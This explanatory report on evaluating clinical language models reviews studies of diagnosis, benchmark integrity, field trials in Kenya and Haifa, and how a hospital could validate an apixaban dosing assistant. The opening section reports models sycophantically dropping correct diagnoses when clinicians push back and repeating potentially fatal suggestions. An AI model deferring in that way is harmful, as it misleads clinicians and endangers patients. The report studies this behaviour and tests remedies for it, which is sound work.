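When a clinician disagrees with GPT-4o and it changes its diagnosis, she learns almost nothing from the change, whereas a change by GPT-5 is useful evidence. However, GPT-5 kept its wrong diagnosis nearly three times out of four, even when the clinician was right.

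Clinicians' reasons affected the models differently. GPT-5 without extra reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis 46% of the time when the clinician gave reasons for a wrong one, and 17% of the time when she merely asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned the correct diagnosis 43% of the time when she gave reasons and 74% when she didn't. This second pattern is similar to Linzmayer and Elhadad's finding that bare assertions can mislead a model more than fabricated clinical claims. A doctor who has learned how one model reacts to her could therefore misjudge how another will react.

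### Remedies that researchers have tested

One simple remedy is to tell the model that the clinician may be wrong. Lopez and colleagues added a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's input for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. When that input was flawed, the models then included the right diagnosis about as often as they had without it, or more often, and they still benefited from expert input. They also repeated far fewer of the mildly and moderately harmful steps. But neither this statement nor an instruction describing the user as inexperienced reliably stopped GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal ones.

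Running the model many times worked better against potentially fatal suggestions. Lopez and colleagues kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of 20 runs. Across all 21 versions, this cut the share of these suggestions that models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%. It kept 73.1% of the expert's helpful steps, so a hospital would lose some good advice.

Another approach is to change the form of the explanation. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The radiologists all diagnosed the same 20 cases, each from a short description and at least one scan.

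| Output | Change in accuracy, compared with no AI | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | +12.2 points | 30% |

Step-by-step reasons produced the best results, and Spitzer and colleagues think they helped radiologists spot the model's errors. The last column doesn't support that, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with these reasons as with hardly any. Part of the gain may have come from GPT-4 being right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%). The advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only cases in which the output was equally right or wrong in every format. Radiologists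 were also about as likely to follow the advice when the explanation was wrong as when it was correct.

In this experiment, radiologists who saw a list were the most likely to adopt the model's first choice when it was wrong. This is awkward for regulators because, until January 2026, the FDA wanted exempt software to offer several options, partly to leave the choice to the doctor.

Warnings about particular answers look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of 72 physicians with AI training. All the physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation.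 Three models from other families supplied the ratings for the traffic light. The physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial can't show which of the two additions helped. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. If all four models had learned the same outdated guideline, the light would be green and the doctor would get no warning. The next trial should use errors that a model made on its own.

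A model's own statement of confidence is a riskier cue. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, describes an experiment in which showing the system's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but made them worse when the system was very certain. Outside medicine, laboratory studies summarised in *PaperTrail* (2026) found that highlighting uncertain words reduced overreliance but often slowed people down, and did not reliably help them tell good answers from bad ones. *PaperTrail* also summarises research in which checkable sources did help people tell them apart. CORA's physicians had checkable sources too, so the benefit may depend on how easily a reader can mistake a related passage for proof.

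Many doctors sensibly prefer to form their own opinion before looking at the model's, but this does not always protect them from its errors. The CORA physicians did so every time and still abandoned 17 of 48 right answers after seeing wrong advice. In the experiment with the declining system, people who made their own assessment first were no better at noticing the decline. Letting users choose when to get advice has a similar weakness. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people were more likely to follow advice they had requested, whether it was right or wrong, and their overall performance did not change.

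The order in which the person and the model give their views matters more for the model. Lopez and colleagues recommend asking a model that tends to agree with people for its view first. They also warn that the person and the model can each sway the other as soon as their views are combined.

### Measuring whether review works

A hospital that relies on doctors to review a model's advice should measure how often their review catches errors, although US law does not require this. In a random sample of cases, it could ask doctors to record their own decision before seeing the advice, and have a panel of specialists later establish the right decision. It could then compare the decisions of the doctor alone, the model alone and the doctor after seeing the advice, to find out whether review removes more errors than it adds.

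The reported rate of harm from wrong advice can depend heavily on which decisions are counted. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which tested an image model with pathologists, reports harm from adopting the model's errors in 0.2% of observations. Counting such harm is good practice, but the figure includes observations in which the model made no error. Calculated the same way, CORA's physicians gave up a right answer for wrong advice in only 2.3% of decisions (17 of 736). They did so in 35% of the decisions where it could have happened (17 of 48), which is the figure that shows how well they resist errors.

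The second figure takes much more data. To estimate a resistance rate of about 65% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, a hospital would need this many cases in which the model was wrong and the doctor had been right:

n = 1.96² × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.10² ≈ 88

With CORA, such cases made up 6.5% of decisions, so collecting 88 of them would take about 1,350 decisions. With a better model they might make up 1%, and the hospital would need 8,800 decisions. It could collect them faster by planting errors in simulated cases, which would be unethical in the care of real patients. But it should keep the errors rare and mix them into ordinary work, because doctors who expect half of the advice to be wrong will check it more carefully than they normally would.

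## Whether good test scores lead to better care

A hospital could know how often its doctors catch a model's errors and still not know whether its patients are any healthier. A correct answer from a model helps a patient only if the doctor was about to make a mistake, acts on the answer and changes the treatment, and the new treatment works better. As an invented example, suppose a very accurate model spots a mistake in 5% of visits, doctors act on half of its warnings, half of those actions change the treatment, and one changed treatment in ten prevents serious harm. The model would then prevent serious harm in about one visit in 800 (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00125).

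Most research evaluates only the model's answers. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 519 evaluations of language models published up to early 2024, of which only 5% used data from real patients. A second review, of 4,609 studies up to late 2025, found only 19 prospective randomised trials that used real-world data.

### Exam questions with missing pictures

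MedQA's test set contains 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Its makers copied them from public websites in 2020. In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright gave the questions to OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, and it answered 95% correctly. They traced the 63 it got wrong to their source question banks and found that 26 (41%) were faulty.

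Fourteen of the faulty questions lacked a picture needed to answer them. One is about diagnosing a woman's heart condition from a pressure-volume graph that MedQA doesn't include. The other 12 were ambiguous, and the question banks had since corrected them. In one, a three-month-old girl has a heart murmur and trouble breathing while she feeds. The listed answer is a missing piece of chromosome 22, but her symptoms could also fit exposure to alcohol in the womb. The question bank later added that she has muscle spasms when someone takes her blood pressure, which points to the missing piece of chromosome, but MedQA still has the old wording.

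Without the 26 faulty questions, o1's score rises to 97% (1,210 / 1,247). MedQA may contain other faulty questions, because the researchers checked only the questions o1 got wrong.

This makes perfect scores on MedQA look odd, such as the one an OpenEvidence model got in September 2026. A model with an 80% chance of matching the answer key on each of the 26 questions would match all of them only about once in 330 attempts (0.8²⁶ ≈ 0.003). It seems more likely that the testers used a corrected version of the test, or that the model had been trained on the questions and answers, which have been public for years.

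Neither o1 nor the smaller o3-mini flagged any of the faulty questions, and GPT-5.2, which Liu and colleagues tried later, flagged only a few. A doctor would ask for the missing graph, but the exam gives no marks for that. The exam also leaves out most of a doctor's work. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) sorts medical uses of language models into five categories, including clinical decisions, writing notes and communicating with patients, and argues that licensing exams don't reflect this variety.

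### When researchers alter the questions

Models can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested this with questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that nobody should be able to answer without seeing an image. Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20%.

| Version of the question | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
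|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the image | 66.3% | 67.4% | 46.3% |
| Image removed | 37.7% | 37.1% | 3.4% |
| Image removed, options reordered | 32.0% | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Image removed, all wrong options replaced | 20.0% | 17.1% | 2.3% |
| With the image, all wrong options replaced | 90.9% | 92.6% | 84.0% |

Without the image, GPT-5 scored almost twice as high as guessing would. This advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers replaced the wrong options, so GPT-5 had probably been using them as clues. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often refused to answer without the image, which is the right thing to do in a clinic but is marked wrong on a benchmark.

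The preprint's figures only partly support its conclusion that leading models "may get confused by the slightest prompt alterations". When the models were given the image, replacing the wrong options made them more accurate, presumably because the new options were easier to rule out. Reordering the options also raised GPT-5's score slightly. A better sign of weakness is that GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% when the image was swapped for one that supported a different option.

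These figures date from September 2025, and the same lead researchers published stress tests in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. The figures also concern images, while many questions from doctors are only text. For text, Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which models did much worse once researchers disrupted the shortcuts that multiple-choice questions allow.

In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) took 240 clinical cases and varied in six ways how each was told. All seven models did well on the clean versions, but their results diverged sharply on the realistic ones. An open model matched or beat the commercial ones on every measure of safety.

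Testing only whether a model's answers stay the same can be misleading, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Some hospitals run compressed versions of models to save computing power. The compressed models in this test seldom changed their answers when the story changed, but they performed very badly.

Newer models may handle all of this better. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* retested 16 models, none newer than June 2025, on altered questions from MedQA and HealthBench. None of these stress tests covers models released in the second half of 2026.

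### Simulated patients

Doctors have to find the facts that a multiple-choice question supplies. Microsoft tried to test this ability in MAI-DxO, a system it announced in June 2025 that has a language model play a panel of doctors. The test used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system started with a short description of each patient and had to ask for any further details or test results. Using OpenAI's o3, it found the right diagnosis in up to 85.5% of cases, while 21 practising physicians from the United States and Britain averaged 20%.

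The physicians could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. They were generalists, and the journal publishes such cases because specialists find them puzzling. In practice, a family doctor would look things up and refer the patient. Every case also had a serious or unusual diagnosis to find, so the test could not show how often the system would alarm a patient with an ordinary headache. The comparison shows that o3 could solve very hard cases when well organised, but it gives little evidence of how many diagnoses a hospital's doctors would miss without it.

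NOHARM, the test built from Stanford doctors' requests for specialist advice, comes closer to ordinary care because it counts harmful omissions as well as harmful recommendations. Most of the severe errors were omissions, which a test with one best answer per question can't detect. In the first version, from December 2025, models' safety scores correlated only moderately with their scores on existing benchmarks (r between 0.61 and 0.64), so benchmark scores accounted for roughly 40% (r²) of the variation in safety scores between models.

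NOHARM still starts from a case that a doctor has written up. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations that varied how much of the history the models received. With the full history, models identified the right diagnosis 97.5% of the time. With only a fifth of the information, they flagged that it was too early to decide in just 13.8% of cases, up from 5.2%, and they did not suggest a wider range of diagnoses. A headache that reaches its worst within seconds can be a sign of bleeding around the brain, and a doctor would know to ask about this if the patient didn't mention it.

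Testers can also raise a score by choosing which cases to count. In one study of an autonomous primary care system that Sivanathan and colleagues discuss, the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of encounters where its confidence passed a threshold, and in 87.0% of the excluded encounters. The higher figure doesn't describe all patients, though excluding uncertain cases would be reasonable if a clinic handed them to a doctor.

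### Members of the public with a chatbot

Researchers at Oxford compared how well language models identify medical conditions on their own and when members of the public use them. They randomly assigned 1,298 people to work through written medical scenarios with help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group without AI. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

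Sivanathan and colleagues report that the models often mentioned the right condition during the conversation. But the models did not ask for missing details, or the user left the condition out of the final answer. The trial tested whether people identified a condition in a made-up scenario, so it did not measure anyone's health. All three models are also old now.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested ChatGPT Health, a newer consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 60 written cases with 16 variations of each. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. The cases were complete and written by clinicians, so user confusion can't explain the errors.

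Doctors should do better than the Oxford participants, since they know which details matter and can recognise a good suggestion. But the trial shows that a hospital can't use a model's score alone to predict how well a doctor and the model will do together.

### Physicians with a model

*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest gains for physicians, from a trial of RaDaR, an open model for diagnosing rare diseases. The trial randomly assigned 84 physicians from 28 hospitals to use the internet either alone or with RaDaR. Each physician diagnosed five written cases from their own specialty, and 76 completed the trial.

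| | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Accuracy with assigned help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Minutes per case | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| High confidence when wrong | 27.1% | 65.9% |

RaDaR's advantage was 21.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7), or about one more correct diagnosis for every five cases. The control group's accuracy more than doubled with internet access alone, although some of that gain may have come from reconsidering the cases. This suggests that Microsoft's ban on search engines put the physicians in its study at a considerable disadvantage.

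The last row of the table is worrying because physicians with RaDaR, although they made fewer wrong diagnoses, were much more often sure of the wrong ones they made. Multiplying the share of wrong diagnoses by the share of those held with high confidence gives about 20% of all cases in the control group (0.720 × 0.271) and 33% in the RaDaR group (0.506 × 0.659). So RaDaR increased both the share of correct diagnoses and the share of confidently wrong ones. A doctor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis may stop looking, whereas an unsure one will probably order another test or ask a colleague.

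Chen and colleagues also ran RaDaR on the records of 113 patients who had made several visits before anyone suspected their disease. In 61% of cases, the model listed the right disease at least one visit before doctors first wrote it down. The average lead was 1.9 months. But the model could list up to ten diseases each time, and nobody counted how many unnecessary tests those lists might have caused. The researchers say they still need to find out whether patients benefit.

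RaDaR's developers trained it on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 that other language models had written from a database of rare diseases and their symptoms. In experiments with a smaller model, training only on the invented cases gave slightly higher accuracy (39.1%) than training only on real ones (37.6%). This suggests that a model can learn useful medicine from text that no clinician wrote, if the facts in it come from a specialist source.

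Most trials have found smaller gains than RaDaR's. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2025), a meta-analysis by Tretow, Feuerriegel and colleagues, combined 15 studies of 498 physicians who diagnosed cases with or without a language model. It reported the effect as Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average score with the model − average score without it) / standard deviation of the scores

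The result was 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29). An update covering 42 studies up to June 2026 found almost the same effect, 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27), according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). If physicians' scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, that would be a gain of 4.4 points. Assuming the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen physician with a model would outscore a randomly chosen one without it about 56% of the time. The same calculation for the RaDaR trial gives a g of about 0.95.

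The average combines results that varied widely by specialty and by model, and because the studies date back to January 2020, they include some very weak models. Even so, the average hardly changed as the number of studies nearly tripled and the models improved. Doctors' ability to recognise good advice may now limit the gain, but the newer studies may also have used harder cases or given the control group better tools. Most of the studies used simulated settings, and the pooled outcome was diagnostic accuracy rather than patients' health.

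### Nearly 10,000 patients in Kenya

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has done some of the most thorough research on language models in real care. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and often have no senior doctor to ask. Penda first gave the officers reminders based on decision trees, but these could not cover the variety of problems they saw. It then built AI Consult, which checks a clinical officer's notes in the background during the visit and shows a warning if something looks wrong. The version in the trial used GPT-4o.

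In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool over about 40,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These figures measure the quality of care. The company that ran the clinics also helped run the study.

Sivanathan and colleagues summarise a separate safety study in 16 Kenyan clinics, which found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians followed them at least partly in 59% of those cases, so harmful advice influenced about 4.6% of visits. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

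*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial that followed. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. An expert panel judged the main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days.

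| Outcome | Kind of outcome | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | Record of care | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | Record of care | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |
| Correct use of antibiotics for fever | Treatment decision | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | Diagnosis | 0.85 (0.67–1.08) |
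| Treatment failure within 14 days | Health | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Death or admission to hospital | Health | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. A ratio above 1 favours the tool for the first four outcomes, and a ratio below 1 favours it for the two health outcomes. Only the two results about notes are clear enough to rule out chance.

In the main comparison, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others, but the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool after adjusting for clinic and clinical officer. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at the clinics that supplied most of the AI patients, the unadjusted percentages would make the tool look worse than it was. The estimates favoured the tool at 14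 of the 16 clinics, though each was very uncertain.

Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. The trial therefore did not establish a reduction, though a small one remains possible and a large one is unlikely. Preventing five failures per 1,000 patients would be worth four cents per patient, and the clinics saved about 15 cents per patient on antibiotics.

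Individual stories can make the effect seem larger. Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The warning may change that child's life, but the trial could miss such a benefit if cases like this are rare, or if a missed diagnosis would cause harm only after the 14 days of follow-up.

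Clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and ignored the rest. The panel thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 72% of cases. Using the tool better might therefore help patients more than improving the model would.

The notes may also have improved more than the care did. AI Consult reads the notes and prompts clinicians to fix them, so a clinician could write a fuller record without examining or treating the patient any differently. Antibiotic use and blood pressure diagnoses did not clearly change, which is consistent with this, although both estimates are imprecise.

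Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, compared health workers' decisions with laboratory tests and with the decisions of physicians present at the clinic, rather than relying on notes alone. On average, help from a language model did not significantly improve agreement with the physicians, detection of the conditions tested for, or the physicians' opinion of the care. Academic physicians who later reviewed a selected sample of cases did see signs of better management of long-term risks. A hospital that judges a tool only by reviewing records could therefore reach a more favourable conclusion than one that examines the patients.

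### An emergency department in Haifa

*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) reports an early emergency department test of SHAKED, a tool that combines several language models. The test compared a unit that had the tool with one that didn't over four weeks and covered 1,138 patients.

*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate and that the researchers found no harm to patients. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Specialist consultations took 9.4 minutes less with SHAKED, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.077). These times describe how the department ran. The test was too small and short to measure an effect on deaths or other serious outcomes.

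Use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. It also fell during shifts: the odds that a doctor would open the tool dropped by 28% with each extra hour at work. For a doctor with a 60% chance of using it at the start of a shift, that implies about a 29% chance four hours later (odds of 1.5 × 0.72⁴ ≈ 0.40). Yesil attributes the overall decline to tiredness, but doctors work early and late hours in every week of a study, so tiredness within a shift can't explain the fall from week to week unless shifts became longer or busier. The novelty may have worn off, or the doctors may have learned which cases the tool helped with. Their odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

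The developers gave a much more favourable account. In July 2026, ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* reported their claim that SHAKED had shortened admission by an hour and the wait for specialists by 25 minutes at Rambam, a hospital in Haifa. The test with a comparison unit found no change in how long patients stayed, though the developers may have measured different times over a longer period. The test deserves more weight because a department can speed up for other reasons, such as a quieter season or extra staff, but differences between the two units could have hidden a small effect.

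### A trial that could settle the question

The Kenyan trial came closest to answering whether a language model makes patients healthier, but serious events were too rare. About 0.4% of the control group died or went into hospital. To detect a fall from 0.4% to 0.3%, with the usual statistical conventions, each group would need:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.004 × 0.996 + 0.003 × 0.997) / 0.001² ≈ 55,000

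That makes 110,000 patients in all, in line with the estimate of more than 100,000 that Agweyu and colleagues report. The true number would be higher because patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each provides less information than an unrelated patient would.

Researchers could get an answer sooner by studying people at higher risk. Suppose 8% of older adults who go home from an emergency department die or need an unplanned hospital admission within 30 days. A trial could detect a fall to 6% with about 2,500 patients in each group, plus more to account for patients who share a doctor. It should randomly assign doctors rather than patients, as Penda did, because a doctor who used the tool for one patient might apply what she learned to the next. Staff who don't know which group a patient was in should determine the outcomes without relying on notes the tool helped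 write.

Adding a third group to the trial would make a disappointing result much easier to interpret. One group of doctors would work as they do now, another would have the tool available, and the third would have to respond to each serious warning before discharging the patient. If only the third group's patients did better, the model's advice would be useful but doctors in the second group would be missing it. If patients did no better in either group with the tool, even though doctors followed its advice, the hospital should look for a better tool or stop paying for this one.

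The control group should be free to use whatever references doctors already use. Many doctors now consult a language model on their phone, so the trial should record how often the control group does this. The trial should also let the supplier update the tool, since hospitals would receive those updates, and log which version produced each answer. The result would then show whether providing the tool helps patients like these, but not whether it helps in family practice, where serious harm is rarer and a trial would need far more patients.

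## What assurance a clinical language model needs before and during use

A trial with thousands of patients takes years, and most hospitals will have to decide whether to use a tool before anyone has tested it in such a trial. They can still collect a lot of evidence before deciding, provided they settle what the tool is for and what result would make them reject it.

Suppose a European hospital wants an assistant that reads patients' records and suggests doses of apixaban, a blood thinner, for people with kidney disease. The kidneys remove part of the drug, so if they work poorly, the drug can build up at the usual dose and cause bleeding. But too low a dose leaves the patient at risk of a stroke.

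One of the hospital's patients is a woman of 78 with atrial fibrillation. She weighs 48 kg and her creatinine is 1.4 mg/dL. European prescribing information recommends 2.5 mg twice a day, half the usual dose, when creatinine clearance is between 15 and 29 mL a minute. (Creatinine clearance is an estimate of how fast the kidneys clean the blood.) The usual formula, with a factor of 0.85 for women, gives her:

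(140 − 78) × 48 × 0.85 / (72 × 1.4) ≈ 25

She should therefore get 2.5 mg. Under the American rule she would get 5 mg, because she meets only one of its three criteria, weight. Laboratories also tend to report a different measure of kidney function, which would be about 39 for her and make her appear safely above the cut-off. A model trained mostly on American text, or one that used the laboratory's figure, could double her dose and cite a genuine document for it.

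The hospital should write down what counts as failure before it tests the model, because a team that has spent months on a tool will be tempted to excuse a bad result. The limits below are examples, and the hospital's own specialists would have to set the real ones.

| Step | Reason for distrust | The assistant fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Stated use | Staff may ask it things nobody tested | it suggests a dose for any of 300 excluded patients |
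| Hazard list | Good averages can hide deadly mistakes | a potentially fatal hazard has no safeguard |
| Disclosure | Nobody can tell where the advice comes from | the supplier won't name the version or announce changes |
| Local cases | Exam scores may mean little for these patients | it makes a severe error in 3,000 cases, or breaks either limit on alarms |
| Paired wording | Lay language and opinions may sway it | the dose changes with the wording in more than 1% of pairs |
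| Citation checks | A real source may not support the answer | more than 1% of cited passages lead to a different dose |
| Silent trial | Real records are messier than test cases | it suggests doses from missing or outdated facts |
| Controlled rollout | Doctors may follow bad advice or ignore good advice | patients' final doses are no better than with an ordinary calculator |
| Monitoring | The model may change or get worse | the version changes unannounced, or error rates pass the agreed limits |

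### Use, hazards and disclosure

The stated use should be narrow enough to test. This assistant would suggest apixaban doses to doctors and pharmacists, for adults with atrial fibrillation and long-standing kidney disease, once a doctor has chosen the drug. It would not suggest a dose for anyone on dialysis, anyone with a clot in the leg or lung, or anyone whose kidney function is changing quickly. The last group is excluded because creatinine takes a day or more to reflect sudden kidney failure, so a formula based on it would overestimate kidney function.

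The software should check for exclusions itself, because a warning in the manual won't stop a tired doctor from asking about an excluded patient with a leg clot. Testers should try it on 300 excluded patients, including some whose reason for exclusion appears only in the free text of a letter.

Next, pharmacists, kidney specialists and hospital IT staff should list what could go wrong, drawing on problems found in real deployments. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at Saint-Luc, the University of Louvain's hospital in Brussels. During its pilot, one doctor reported that it seemed to confuse preventive and therapeutic anticoagulation, which call for different doses. It also misread parts of a bleeding-risk score and missed pathology results that the hospital's system had not indexed correctly.

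| Hazard | Possible harm | Severity | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the laboratory's kidney figure instead of creatinine clearance | Double dose, major bleeding | Could kill | An ordinary program calculates the clearance |
| Uses a weight from two years ago | Dose too high or too low | Could kill | Show the date, and refuse old weights |
| Confuses preventing clots with treating them | Dose too high or too low | Could kill | Require the reason for treatment |
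| Overlooks ibuprofen in a clinic letter | More bleeding | Serious | List every drug it found, with the source |
| Takes three minutes to answer | The doctor goes without advice | Minor | Keep the usual calculator on the same screen |

This step depends on medical understanding more than any other. To identify the first hazard, the people who write the list must know that there are two measures of kidney function and that the dosing rule uses the less convenient one, even if the model lacks that knowledge.

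The supplier then has to disclose what the hospital is buying. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry coalition, issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. This guidance suggests asking vendors how they tested the tool for its intended use, how they looked for bias, and whether they will validate it on a sample like the hospital's own patients. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA*, adds model cards, short documents about a model's purpose, testing and limits.

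For the dosing assistant, the hospital also needs to know the exact model version, the supplier's hidden instructions to the model, and the date and country of every document the assistant can retrieve. It can ask what share of the training text was medical and whether physicians rated the answers. But it shouldn't reject a good supplier for not knowing, because the hospital will learn more from testing the assistant on its own patients than from that figure.

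### Local cases and rare errors

The hospital can now run the assistant on the records of past patients. To set the expert standard, two specialist pharmacists and a kidney doctor decide the right dose for each patient without seeing the assistant's answer, and discuss any cases they disagree on.

The number of cases depends on how rare an error the hospital wants to rule out. If the assistant makes severe errors at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 cases:

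0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

An assistant that makes a severe error in 1 of every 1,000 cases would get through a 3,000-case test without one only about one time in 20. If a hospital sees no severe errors in such a test, it can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, the upper bound after n cases without a severe error is about 3/n, so 300 such cases would rule out only rates above 1 in 100.

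An assistant that passes with no severe errors could still make about three a year in a hospital with 3,000 such patients annually. Good assistants will also often fail, since one with a true severe-error rate of 1 in 3,000 would make at least one such error in 63% of these tests. The hospital could allow a single error and keep the same bound, but it would need about 4,700 cases and would have to choose that rule in advance. A supplier whose assistant fails can fix the fault and try again on new cases, since passing the old ones would prove little.

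The cases must also be independent. Ten questions about each of 300 patients produce 3,000 answers, but if the assistant misreads a patient's weight, it will probably get all ten of that patient's questions wrong. At worst, the 3,000 answers provide only as much information as 300 independent cases. The same problem arises when a program generates thousands of cases from a few dozen templates.

Gondara, Simkin and Devji (2024), in *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting*, describe a real audit of this general kind. Their models sort pathology reports for the cancer registry of British Columbia, deciding which describe a tumour that the registry must record. Experts classify a random sample of reports without knowing the models' verdicts, and the audit tests whether the two differ by less than a chosen margin, δ. Gondara and colleagues expected the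 experts to be 98% accurate and accepted a margin of two percentage points, which gave:

N = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.96) / 0.02)² × 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 1,506

The blinding is worth copying, but the margin would be far too wide for a blood thinner. A model could pass with 20 more errors per 1,000 cases than the experts, however serious those errors were. The audit also sampled only reports that an older rule-based program had marked as tumours, so it could not find tumours the program had missed. Similarly, a hospital that reviewed only the patients its assistant flagged could not find those the assistant had missed.

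The test should compare the language model with an ordinary dose calculator filled in by a pharmacist. The apixaban rule is short, and a calculator applies it perfectly if the inputs are right. The language model can add value by finding relevant details in the record, such as a recent weight in a nurse's note or ibuprofen in a clinic letter. If it doesn't find them better than busy staff do, the hospital should keep the calculator.

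### Why missed and false alarms need separate limits

Suppose the assistant also checks existing prescriptions and raises an alarm when a dose looks too high. It can fail to warn about an unsafe dose, or warn about a safe one. Two invented assistants check 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are on an unsafe dose:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe doses missed | 5 | 40 |
| False alarms | 45 | 10 |
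| Overall accuracy | 95% | 95% |

A missed overdose can lead to a fatal bleed, while a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a pharmacist's time. If the hospital considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, model A's 5 misses and 45 false alarms give a weighted total of 145 (5 × 20 + 45). Model B's 40 misses and 10 false alarms give 810 (40 × 20 + 10), even though the two models are equally accurate.

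Decision theory turns this ratio into a threshold for acting, where *harm* is the cost of an unnecessary alarm and *benefit* is what a justified one saves:

p* = harm / (harm + benefit) = 1 / (1 + 20) ≈ 5%

The assistant should warn whenever it estimates more than about a 5% chance that a dose is unsafe, even if most of those warnings are false.

The hospital could combine both kinds of mistake into one weighted score, but its doctors may not agree on the weight of 20. False alarms also do more harm as they accumulate, because they cause alert fatigue. An assistant that warned about all 1,000 patients would miss no unsafe doses but raise 19 false alarms for every true one. It is safer to set a separate limit for each kind of mistake, such as at most 10% of unsafe doses missed and at most one false alarm per true one. Assistant A just meets both limits, while assistant B misses far too many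 unsafe doses. But with only 50 unsafe doses in the test, A's true miss rate could be from about 3% to 22%, so the hospital should add more unsafe doses to the test.

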